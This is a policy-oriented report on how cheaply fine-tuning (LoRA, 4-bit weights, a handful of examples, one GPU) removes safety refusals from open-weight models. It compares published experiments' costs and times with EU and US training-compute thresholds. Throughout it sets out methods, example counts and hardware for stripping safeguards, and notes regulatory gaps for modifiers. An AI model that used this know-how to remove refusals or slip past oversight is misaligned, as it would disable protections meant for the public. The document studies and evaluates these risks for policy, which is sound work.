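# The compute cost of fine-tuning away a model's refusals, compared with regulatory compute thresholds

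## What is safety removal, and what does a compute threshold measure?

Safety removal is the alteration of an AI language model so that it stops refusing harmful requests but keeps its other abilities. Anyone with modest equipment can attempt it on an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has put online for download. A compute threshold is a legally set amount of training computation above which a model's developer takes on duties, such as notifying a regulator or assessing the model for serious risks. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have relied on such thresholds to decide which models need attention. Whether regulators could use a threshold to identify someone who trains the refusals out of an existing model depends on what that training involves.

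### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what text it produces in response to an input. Training sets these numbers. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer gradually adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting an enormous body of text. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, estimates that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no consistent tendency to refuse requests.

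A second stage, post-training, uses far less data. The developer shows the model examples of good answers, or rewards the answers that people prefer. Safety training is part of this stage. The developer trains the model to decline requests for things like malware or hate speech. This teaches the model when to withhold an answer, but does little to erase the knowledge needed to give one.

The best simple evidence for that last point comes from experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat, described in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. After further training on a handful of harmful examples, both models answered a wide range of harmful requests, including kinds that were not in the training examples. The researchers concluded that the training had broadly removed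 the guardrails and exposed behaviour that was already there. The inference is indirect, but a few examples could hardly have taught either model so many subjects. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the refusals, though by less, so a company that adapts a model for its own business can weaken them unintentionally.

### What changes when the weights are public

While a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can filter requests, watch for misuse and repair faults for every user at once. The developer loses that control after publishing the model's weights. Hosting sites can delete a dangerous model, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall the copies people have already saved or make those people install an update. Publishing the weights also lets researchers examine the model for flaws, hospitals or firms run it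 without sending sensitive data elsewhere, and speakers of minority languages adapt it to their own use. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, so the abilities that an open model's refusals restrict are considerable.

Some companies also let customers train closed models through a paid online service, which is how the Stanford HAI researchers altered GPT-3.5 Turbo. The company running the service handles the training data and can shut down the altered model. With an open-weight model, the whole process can take place on a machine the developer has no access to.

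### Fine-tuning, LoRA and the single graphics card

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a small set of examples. At each step, as in any other training, the computer runs an example through the model, measures the error in the output, works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed to that error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of memory. The computer has to hold the model, a correction for each weight, and the running averages that the training method uses to size the next correction, often at higher numerical precision than the model needs for ordinary use. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) puts the requirement for a model with 65 billion parameters at more than 780 gigabytes, or about twelve bytes per parameter. No single graphics processor (GPU, the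 type of chip used for most AI training) could hold that much.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this burden. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing the original weights and training a small add-on beside them. A model's weights are stored in large tables, or matrices. Full fine-tuning changes a matrix W, while LoRA leaves W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 12,288 rows and columns, as in OpenAI's GPT-3, it holds about 151 million numbers. With a "rank" of 4, meaning that B has four columns and A has four rows, the two thin matrices together hold about 98,000. B starts out as all zeros, so before training the altered model behaves exactly like the original.

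For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the size of the file saved afterwards from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The owner of this smaller file, called an adapter, can send it to anyone who has the same base model. The recipient can merge it into the weights with one addition, and the model then runs as fast as before.

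Most of the remaining memory goes to storing the frozen weights. Dettmers and colleagues reduced this by storing each frozen weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16 and training a LoRA adapter on top at normal precision. The 65-billion-parameter model then fitted into less than 48 gigabytes, the capacity of one professional card, with no loss in the quality of the result. In *FinLoRA* (2024), a study of models for financial tasks, an adapter for the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 had 4.7 million trainable numbers. Training it took about 31 gigabytes with 16-bit weights, or 8 gigabytes with 4-bit weights, which is within reach of a gaming computer. The 70-billion-parameter version needed about 43 gigabytes with 4-bit weights.

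LoRA saves much less calculation than memory. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, counts the multiply-and-add steps needed to train a square weight matrix with N rows and N columns. For each input, full fine-tuning takes N² steps to run the input through the matrix, N² to pass the error back to earlier layers, and N² to work out the correction for each weight, or 3N² in all. LoRA skips the last N² and adds 6NR steps for an adapter of rank R. With N at 4,096 and R at 8, LoRA takes about 67% as many steps as full fine-tuning. In the company's experiments, LoRA with well-chosen settings learned as well as full fine-tuning on small to medium datasets. It fell behind when the data held more information than the adapter could store, and with some settings it fell behind even on small datasets.

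So LoRA's main effect is to let a person use one chip instead of many. The number of operations depends mostly on the size of the model and the amount of text it processes. Developers pre-train today's leading models on tens of trillions of tokens (word fragments). Safety removal takes so few operations mainly because it uses a tiny fraction of that amount of text.

### FLOP, FLOP/s and GPU-hours

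The unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour, and it is the unit in which cloud companies rent out chips and many researchers report their compute use.

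The number of operations a chip performs is its speed multiplied by its running time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.1×10^18 FLOP in an hour and 1.9×10^20 in a week (604,800 seconds). These figures are upper limits, because chips in real training runs spend part of their time waiting for data and do not reach their rated speed. A faster chip performs more operations per GPU-hour than an A100, so two experiments with the same GPU-hours can differ severalfold in FLOP.

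### How researchers tell that the refusals are gone

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. The rate depends heavily on who or what decides that an answer counts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight ways of getting past refusals by rewording the request or otherwise changing the input, without changing the model's weights. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic had a success rate of 96.0% by a check that only looked for stock phrases of refusal, but 2.7% when another language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. Of the 50 answers reviewed from one of the three models tested, 31 only translated the request back into English.

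The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. A request with a 1% chance of success on each independent try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to an unaltered Llama 2 model 100 times each, in their original wording, and the stricter judge found at least one successful answer for half of the requests. A success rate for an altered model is therefore of little use unless the same judge has also scored the original model with the same number of tries.

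A model gives useful help with a harmful request only when it is both willing and able to. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores a refusal as zero and any other answer between 0 and 1, according to how specific and convincing it is. The paper compared several automatic judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses. The phrase-matching check overstated success by 0.48 on that scale, while the paper's own method, applied by a language model, overstated it by 0.01. The paper also found that many tricks for evading refusals made the model less capable, so that it complied but gave poor answers.

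Clumsy fine-tuning can do the same kind of damage, so careful studies of safety removal also test general ability. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as successfully altered only if it complies with more harmful requests and largely keeps its general capabilities. The researchers tried nine forms of tampering, most of them types of fine-tuning. For each, they kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. All 21 open-weight models in their main comparison, including five that other researchers had hardened, scored above 0.74 for harmfulness on the StrongREJECT scale. None had more than about 8 billion parameters. Without the limit on lost ability, some models scored as even more harmful, but they may have been too degraded to give practical help.

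### Why lawmakers count training compute

A compute threshold attaches a legal duty or presumption to a number of FLOP. The European Commission, for example, treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. One A100 GPU running at its rated speed would need about ten years to do that much computation.

Regulators care about what a model can do and what harm could follow, but both are hard to measure in advance. Training compute is easier to measure. A developer can estimate it before training from the model's design and the amount of data, and a cloud company can check it afterwards without seeing the design or data. It also reflects the scale of a developer's effort. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in chip rental and a run of 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold does not affect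 students and small firms. Models trained with more compute, by the same methods, have also tended to perform better.

That relation is loose. More compute tends to go with better prediction, better prediction with more ability, and more ability with more risk, but not always. Heim and Koessler therefore defend the threshold as an "initial filter" that identifies models for closer examination and leaves the choice of safeguards to later tests. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy". It has also become a less complete proxy as reinforcement learning (a form of post-training by reward) and the computing power a model uses while it answers have grown in importance (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). According to a survey of existing rules in *Beyond Training* (2026), every threshold regime attaches its duties to training rather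 than to running the model afterwards.

Fine-tuning falls on the training side of that line, but Heim and Koessler recommended leaving it out of the count. They wrote that it usually takes about 1% of the compute of pre-training, with a few larger exceptions, and that many people may fine-tune the same model many times, so measuring each version would create a lot of work for little information. This is sensible when fine-tuning adds a little ability to a model that regulators have already examined. Safety removal adds almost no ability, but it undoes the developer's precaution while keeping everything that pre-training produced, and it barely changes the total compute. Lawmakers designed the rule to find the largest training runs, so it is poorly suited to detecting safety removal.

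## How much has safety removal cost in published experiments?

Researchers have removed the refusals from language models for free in the cheapest experiment and for under $250 in the most expensive. The final training run took tens of GPU-hours in one 2023 experiment and one minute in a 2024 experiment, and the number of training examples has ranged from about 18,000 down to one. Some of the cost figures include both writing the examples and renting a chip, some include only the rental, and hardly any include failed runs.

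### The first experiments, in 2023

Meta gave Llama 2-Chat a good deal of safety training and released it in 2023 in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) reports undoing that training in the 13-billion-parameter version for less than $200 while keeping the model's general abilities. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024), a later paper in the same series, adds that this took tens of GPU-hours and about 18,000 question-and-answer pairs, which Volkov describes as low-quality.

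In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), from the same group, removed the refusals from all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat, including the largest, and from a model by the French company Mistral. They used one GPU to train a LoRA adapter on top of weights stored in fewer bits. Their budget, again under $200, covered GPU rental and machine-generated training examples, about 5,000 pairs by Volkov's count.

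They tested the 70-billion-parameter model on 783 harmful requests they prepared themselves. The original model refused 744 of them, or 95%, and the altered model refused five. A person read every answer from the altered model to catch refusals that a search for stock phrases would miss. The altered model did about as well as the original on tests of general ability, scoring 63% against 62% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and 83% against 82% on a test of finishing everyday sentences.

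Lermen and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with rewording requests to get around refusals. With rewording, the unaltered Llama 2-Chat models still refused between 35% and 55% of the requests in another standard set. The fine-tuned 7- and 70-billion-parameter models refused none. This comparison is fairer than one with the unaltered models and ordinary requests, since anyone can try rewording a request for free.

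Other groups found in the same year that far fewer examples were enough. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues needed only ten harmful examples, at "very little cost", in the experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat that Stanford HAI summarised. Xianjun Yang and colleagues used roughly a hundred, according to the policy paper *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026). So removing refusals did not require the thousands of pairs used in the Llama experiments. A larger or better set may still give more thorough results, and later experiments provide some evidence on this.

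### Where the money went

Of the 2023 teams, only Zhan, Fang and colleagues published itemised costs. *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* describes how they fine-tuned GPT-4, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and with the company's cooperation. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of safety training.) After training on 340 examples, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 94.9% of 59 test requests, up from 6.8%. A person judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. GPT-4's MMLU score fell from 82.0% to 81.3%, and its largest fall on any of the five ability tests was three points.

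Zhan and colleagues estimated that repeating their work would cost just under $245. Preparing the data accounted for $180, about three quarters of the total, and fine-tuning for $63. Of the $180, $135 was for writing the harmful requests. The rest was for having an uncensored model answer the requests and paying people to discard the harmless answers. At the quoted price of 8 cents an answer, the sorting cost about $43, which leaves about $2 for the chip time to generate the answers.

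The estimate is less precise than it looks. Student assistants wrote 78 requests in about an hour, for $17, and the researchers took another 520 from a published collection. They then scaled up the $17 as though they had paid students to write all 598. Counting only the hour the students worked, preparation cost about $62, almost the same as the $63 for training. The $63 is also a guess, because OpenAI did not yet sell GPT-4 fine-tuning to the public. The researchers assumed a price thirty times that of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for which the same job cost $2.10. These are retail prices that include whatever margin OpenAI charges, so they are a poor guide to how much computation the training used.

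With an open-weight model there is no such margin, so the training costs only chip rental, and people's time makes up an even larger share of the total cost.

### From hours to minutes in 2024

Volkov repeated the experiment on Meta's Llama 3 in July 2024. Using ordinary LoRA on 4-bit weights and one A100 chip, he removed the refusals from the 8-billion-parameter version in five minutes for less than $0.50, and from the 70-billion-parameter version in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Newer methods, including one that requires no training, cut the times to one minute for the smaller model and 30 minutes for the larger. He also removed the smaller model's refusals in half an hour on a weaker chip that Google offers for free through Colab.

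Volkov tested the altered models on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests sorted by subject. Excluding copyright, the 8-billion-parameter model answered 0–23% of the requests in each category before fine-tuning and 86–97% after. The larger model's range rose from 6–40% to 91–100%.

Volkov found little loss of general ability, which is true of most of his tests but less so of arithmetic. On grade-school word problems, the small model fell from 76% to 68% and the large one from 92% to 87%. Scores on the MMLU exam changed by two points or less. He used shortened versions of these tests to save time, so some of the change may be noise.

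Volkov's paper is known partly for its claim that removing safety training took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The 2024 figure is his own measurement, and the 2023 figure comes from private communication with the BadLlama team. He extrapolated the 2022 figure from Alpaca, a Stanford project that taught a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions in 24 GPU-hours. He multiplied this by the ratio of model sizes to get about 220 GPU-hours for a 65-billion-parameter model. Alpaca dates from 2023 and did not involve removing safety training.

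The comparison also combines several sources of time savings. Volkov compares models of similar ability, and by 2024 an 8-billion-parameter model scored about as well on MMLU as the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's first Llama model. Using a model one-eighth the size greatly reduces training time even without any improvement in fine-tuning. Between large models, the time still fell about 300-fold, from 220 hours to 45 minutes. A good part of that fall comes from using less text, because Alpaca's training set was three to ten times as large as the sets Volkov used. Much of the rest comes from software, with Volkov crediting better scheduling of work inside the chip for an eightfold speed-up.

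The trend in dollars is less reliable than the trend in hours. In a summary of the project, Volkov describes an improvement from $200 to $0. But the $200 for the 2023 experiment on a 70-billion-parameter model included the cost of making the training examples, while Volkov reused examples from the earlier papers. Anyone without those examples would have had to find or make a set before starting the five-minute fine-tuning.

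### Experiments since 2025

Later researchers have mostly assumed that removal takes little compute and have studied the consequences. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) published software that removes a model's refusals and tests the model before and after. Their training set has 51 examples. According to their shorter account, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), the software can fine-tune models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a single machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, though they had tried it only up to 70 billion. In tests on models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, compliance with requests about biological weapons rose steeply after the removal.

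In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) started from Meta's Llama 2 base models, which had no safety training, and added it themselves because companies do not publish their safety data. This took about ten hours on eight GPUs, or 80 GPU-hours. Undoing it with 100 harmful examples took about three minutes. The paper does not give the number of GPUs for this step, so it used between 0.05 GPU-hours (one GPU) and 0.4 (eight GPUs).

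On those numbers, building the safeguards took 200 to 1,600 times as much compute as removing them, but this ratio overstates the difference because the ten hours also covered teaching the base model to hold a conversation. Safety examples made up at most 13% of the training data, which also included 52,000 ordinary dialogues. The three-minute run raised the share of harmful answers from 3% to 64% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 9% to 73% in the 13-billion-parameter one. Training the smaller model on a hundred harmless examples, which the researchers had specially selected, raised its share slightly more, to 70%. Hsiung and colleagues did not report the models' general ability after the harmful runs, so some of those answers may have come from a damaged model.

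In the widest comparison of methods, *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (April 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues applied six kinds of fine-tuning to four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 390 examples. They asked each altered model 1,900 harmful questions, and three AI judges voted on the answers. The unaltered models gave unsafe answers to 29% of the questions on average. LoRA raised this to 59%, full fine-tuning to 71%, and the most effective method, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, to 75%.

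LoRA fine-tuning on thirteen examples considerably weakened the safety of three of the four models, and the effect levelled off beyond about 65 examples. The choice of examples also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the hundred examples Yang's team had used in 2023, an average of 44% of answers across all six methods were unsafe, compared with 52% with the Zhang team's own examples.

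Google's Gemma 2 was the exception. LoRA raised its rate of harmful answers only from 2% to 9%, while the most effective method raised it to 80%. The resistance probably comes from Google's particular safety training, because when Hsiung and colleagues gave a Gemma 2 base model their own safety training, a hundred examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 8% to 90%. The two teams used different judges and training methods, so this explanation is an inference, not a finding of either team.

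Zhang and colleagues found that methods that only imitate example answers were the quickest. The most effective method, which is based on pairs, took slightly longer, and the other pair-based method took much longer. Storing the weights in 4 bits saved the most memory but took a little more time, and they judged it the best compromise for someone with limited equipment. On models of this size, all the methods need little compute.

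*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) describes GRP-Obliteration, which removes a model's safety training using one prompt and no example answer, while preserving the model's usefulness. This is the smallest data requirement on record. The technique uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers to the prompt and training strengthens the ones that score well. Generating those answers adds computation, so training on one prompt this way may take more GPU time than training on a hundred ready-made examples. The number of examples is therefore a poor guide to compute when reinforcement learning is involved.

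Published results for the newest models rarely include a price. Russinovich removed refusals from eight models with up to 122 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen 3.5 and Google's Gemma 4, by editing the weights directly instead of training. He says this takes "minutes on consumer hardware". Some open-weight models are now far larger than any in the timed experiments. Kimi K3, one of the largest, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1,400 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. That is many times what one GPU can hold, so the claim that a single GPU is enough applies to models of around 70 billion parameters, not to the largest available.

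### The figures side by side

The table lists the fine-tuning experiments by date. The studies used different test questions and judges, so the percentages are more useful for seeing the change within each study than for comparing studies. A dash marks a missing value.

| Study | Model | Examples | Time, hardware and money | Effect on refusals | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gade and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2-Chat, 13 billion parameters | about 18,000 | tens of GPU-hours; under $200 | safety training undone | retained |
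| Lermen and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2-Chat, 70 billion | about 5,000 | one GPU; under $200 including data | refusals from 95% to 0.6% | MMLU from 62% to 63% |
| Qi and colleagues, 2023, in Stanford HAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat | 10 | "very little cost" | most harmful requests answered | – |
| Yang and colleagues, 2023, in Toh and Jain | open-weight models | about 100 | – | safety training undone | – |
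| Zhan and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 (closed) | 340 | under $245, of which $63 for training (estimate) | harmful answers from 7% to 95% | MMLU from 82% to 81% |
| Volkov, 2024 | Llama 3, 8 billion | 5,000 or 18,000 | 5 minutes on one A100; under $0.50 | harmful answers from 0–23% to 86–97%, by category | MMLU from 58% to 57%; arithmetic from 76% to 68% |
| Volkov, 2024 | Llama 3, 70 billion | 5,000 or 18,000 | 45 minutes on one A100; under $2.50 | harmful answers from 6–40% to 91–100%, by category | MMLU from 72% to 74%; arithmetic from 92% to 87% |
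| Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, up to 70 billion | 51 | one machine with up to eight H100s | steep rise in compliance | somewhat poorer answers to ordinary questions than after direct weight editing |
| Hsiung and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 2 with the team's own safety training, 7 billion | 100 | about 3 minutes | harmful answers from 3% to 64% | not tested after harmful runs |
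| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | four models, 7 to 9 billion | 13 to 390 | – | unsafe answers from 29% to 59% (LoRA) or 75% (best method) | average score from 75 to 69 (LoRA) or 74 (best method) |
| GRP-Obliteration, in Russinovich, 2026 | – | 1 prompt | – | safety training undone | retained |

### Has the price kept falling?

Volkov predicted at the end of his 2024 paper that a further two- to tenfold reduction in cost "should be possible in 2025". None of the later experiments in the table uses the same model, chip and measure of success as his, so none directly tests the prediction. The indirect evidence is mixed.

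Published running times show no clear decline. Hsiung and colleagues took three minutes on a 7-billion-parameter model, and Volkov took five minutes on an 8-billion-parameter one. The three-minute run used less GPU time only if it ran on a single GPU. If it used all eight, it took 24 GPU-minutes, about five times Volkov's total. Hsiung and colleagues were also not trying to minimize running time, which further weakens the comparison.

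The amount of training text better supports the forecast. A run on 100 examples, even with several passes over them, processes a small fraction of the text in a run on 5,000, and that alone could produce a saving within Volkov's range. But small training sets were not new in 2025, since Qi and colleagues had used ten examples in 2023. It is also unclear whether smaller sets remove refusals as completely. After training on 100 examples, Hsiung's two Llama 2 models gave harmful answers 64% and 73% of the time and a Gemma 2 model did so 90% of the time, compared with 86% to 100% for Volkov's Llama 3 models after LoRA training, excluding copyright. The two papers used different tests, which could explain any gap.

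The cost of renting chips stopped being a serious obstacle to removing safety training from models of up to 70 billion parameters in 2024 at the latest. A tenfold saving on a 50-cent run is only 45 cents, so the forecast now matters little to anyone but specialists. Further efficiency gains would matter mainly for models too large for one machine.

In September 2026, Toh and Jain still put the cost of removing safety training at a few hundred dollars, citing the 2023 experiments. That remains a reasonable budget for a whole small project, including new training data, but it is about eighty times the price of the computation alone on a 70-billion-parameter model.

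### What the prices leave out

Published running times describe the run that worked, but researchers usually need several attempts to find settings that remove the refusals without damaging the model. Dombrowski and colleagues built an automatic search for good settings into their toolkit because earlier work had shown that small differences can determine whether a removal succeeds. None of the teams reports its project's total GPU time, including failed runs. Hsiung and colleagues had 24 high-end GPUs available for experiments in which one harmful run lasted three minutes.

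Counting the missing runs would still leave the totals low. At Volkov's price for the 70-billion-parameter model, a hundred failed attempts would add at most $250. Chip prices also vary. Zhan and colleagues assumed $6.50 an hour for an A100, roughly twice the rate implied by Volkov's figures, but doubling the rate would raise the cost of a $2.50 run to only about $5.

Testing often uses more computation than training. Zhang and colleagues trained on at most 390 examples, then had each altered model answer 1,900 questions and three other models read every answer. Someone who only wants a model that complies can skip nearly all of this testing and try a few questions by hand. Research budgets therefore tend to exceed what a misuser would spend on computing.

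Skilled labour is harder to price. Volkov submitted an early version of his work as a four-week project for a course on AI alignment, and he drew on his colleagues' earlier papers and data. Four weeks of an expert's time costs thousands of dollars in wages, far more than any other item in the table, but much of that time went into comparing methods rather than altering one model.

Only the first person to remove a model's refusals needs this compute, because most people who want an unrestricted model can download one. The adapter that Volkov's method produces is under 100 megabytes, and anyone with a copy of the same Llama 3 model can add it to remove the refusals immediately. He noted that a good public version of Llama 3 70B without refusals appeared 20 days after the model's release. By 2026, according to Russinovich, such versions were appearing within days of the release of almost every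 popular model.

### Answers that comply but are wrong

All these experiments mainly measure whether a model still refuses. Volkov warns that a model can score perfectly on attack success while producing gibberish. His altered models answered most HarmBench requests but did badly on requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Across two model sizes and three methods, the success rate on those requests stayed flat or fell in five of six cases, and in the sixth it rose only from 33% to 38%. The test counts only an accurate reproduction as a success on these requests, so fine-tuning could make a model willing to answer but could not supply text it had never memorised.

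Dombrowski and colleagues built this distinction into their measure, which multiplies the share of dangerous open-ended requests the model complies with by its accuracy on a multiple-choice exam about related, mostly harmless knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. A model that complies with 90% of requests and gets 50% of the exam right scores 0.45. The measure is only a stand-in, because passing a multiple-choice exam does not prove that a model can give workable instructions, and random guessing among four options already earns 25%. The researchers used the exam because a public set of dangerous questions with expert answers would itself be a hazard.

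By this measure, the difference between the original and altered models widened with model size in both families tested. Fine-tuning on the same 51 examples makes small models comply too, but larger models have more knowledge to draw on when they answer. The potential harm from safety removal therefore does not rise with the compute required in any simple way, because the model's knowledge grows while the training data stays the same.

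Some experiments also tested how far altered models comply with requests unlike their training examples. Zhan and colleagues put 16 harder requests to their altered GPT-4. It answered ten outright and the other six only after the researchers had persuaded it over several turns of conversation. The original GPT-4 kept refusing even after such persuasion. A success rate of 95% on requests that resemble the training examples therefore overstates the effect on unfamiliar ones, although a persistent user could still get answers.

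Russinovich's work gives a rare indication of how often compliant answers are wrong. He trained models to give plausible but false answers if their refusals were removed, then compared them with ordinary models after removing the refusals from both. His test requests concerned chemical and biological hazards, and an AI judge looked for errors that would make the instructions fail. In each of the seven models where the defence worked, at least 51% of answers had such an error, and the smallest increase over the ordinary version was 27 percentage points. At least one ordinary model must therefore have given answers with such errors at least 24% of the time. Answers that passed the judge were not necessarily right in every detail, and a user without the expertise to check them cannot tell which are sound.

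## Which laws set compute thresholds, and what do they say about modified models?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois use training compute to decide which AI developers take on extra duties. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The three states set their threshold for "frontier models" at 10^26. Only the EU has a rule written for downstream modifiers, the people and companies that alter a model somebody else developed. It normally applies only if the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original training. The state laws count fine-tuning toward a model's total, but their duties apply to people who have themselves used, or plan to use, 10^26 operations.

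### The EU's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. The Act defines these models without a compute threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add the 10^23 FLOP criterion, which applies to models that generate text or speech, or that make images or video from text.

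The Commission chose compute because it is proportional to both the number of parameters and the amount of training data, so a single figure reflects both. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about 10^23 FLOP. This figure is only a guide. A model that just transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose with less than 10^23.

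A company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market is its "provider" and must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers who release a model under a fully open licence and publish its weights are exempt from the documentation requirement.

The 10^25 threshold is in the Act itself. Above it, the law presumes that a model is among the most capable and so poses systemic risk, and the exemption for open models no longer applies. According to the European Commission, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can place a model below 10^25 in the same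 class if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the leading ones, but not by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission treats safeguards as part of the provider's continuing duty to reduce risk. Refusals are a safeguard, so a model above 10^25 belongs in the top class both before and after someone removes them. The original provider of a large open-weight model therefore already has duties based on what the model can do.

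These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Most published removal experiments used Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and any of these that Meta offered in the EU fall into this group. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and European rules through June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the same two EU thresholds.

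### The one-third rule for modified models

The AI Act's preamble says that people can fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one, but the Act does not specify when the person doing this becomes the new model's provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, a downstream modifier counts as a provider only after making a "significant change" to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

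The count covers only the compute spent on the modification. A modifier becomes a provider by using more than 10^24 FLOP if the original training took 3×10^24, or more than 10^25 if it took 3×10^25. The Commission preferred a ratio to a fixed number because training on the same amount of new text takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed number would treat identical modifications differently depending on the model's size.

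If the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the Commission uses one third of the relevant legal threshold instead. This is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and about 3.3×10^22 if it does not. These are the lowest values the ordinary rule could produce, except in unusual cases, such as when the Commission has classed a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk. For an original trained with 5×10^24 FLOP, the ordinary threshold is about 1.7×10^24, fifty times the fallback of 3.3×10^22, so a company planning a large modification has a good reason to find out the original figure.

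The Commission chose a third for three reasons. It expects that much extra training to change the model significantly, to involve enough new data to raise copyright questions, and, for models with systemic risk, to alter the risk in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee. These reasons make sense for a company that continues training a model on a large scale. They are a poor basis for assuming that smaller modifications change little, since fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to undo the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat.

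A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only its changes, and its copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and carry out the full set of tests, risk assessments and security measures.

The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications might meet the criterion at the time and called it "primarily forward-looking". It expects the number to grow as companies use more compute to adapt models.

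### Can the EU reach a smaller modification?

The Commission's underlying test is whether the modification significantly changed the model, and the one-third compute threshold is only an indication of that. Removing the refusals from a highly capable model barely affects its generality or capabilities, but it could plausibly change its systemic risk. The guidelines also call for case-by-case assessment. On this reading, the Commission could treat someone who removed a model's refusals as a provider even though the work took very little compute.

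In its published answers to common questions, however, the European Commission says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. It says the high threshold is meant to spare most people who fine-tune models. A modifier who relied on this statement would have a strong defence. A lawyer could also argue that if safeguards do not reduce a model's systemic risk when the Commission classifies it, removing them does not increase that risk. Neither document binds the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final word on what the Act means, so the broader reading remains possible but weak.

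To count as a provider, a modifier must also place the model on the EU market, which means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for money or free of charge. Someone who removes a model's refusals and keeps the result has not supplied it. Someone who uploads the altered model to a public site has, but a hobbyist could argue that this was not commercial. The rule applies most clearly to companies with products to sell, which have the least reason to want a model without refusals.

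When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through its developer's paid service, the developer keeps the weights. The Commission says that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification. Under the EU approach, OpenAI might therefore count as the party that modified GPT-4 when Zhan and colleagues removed the model's refusals through OpenAI's service.

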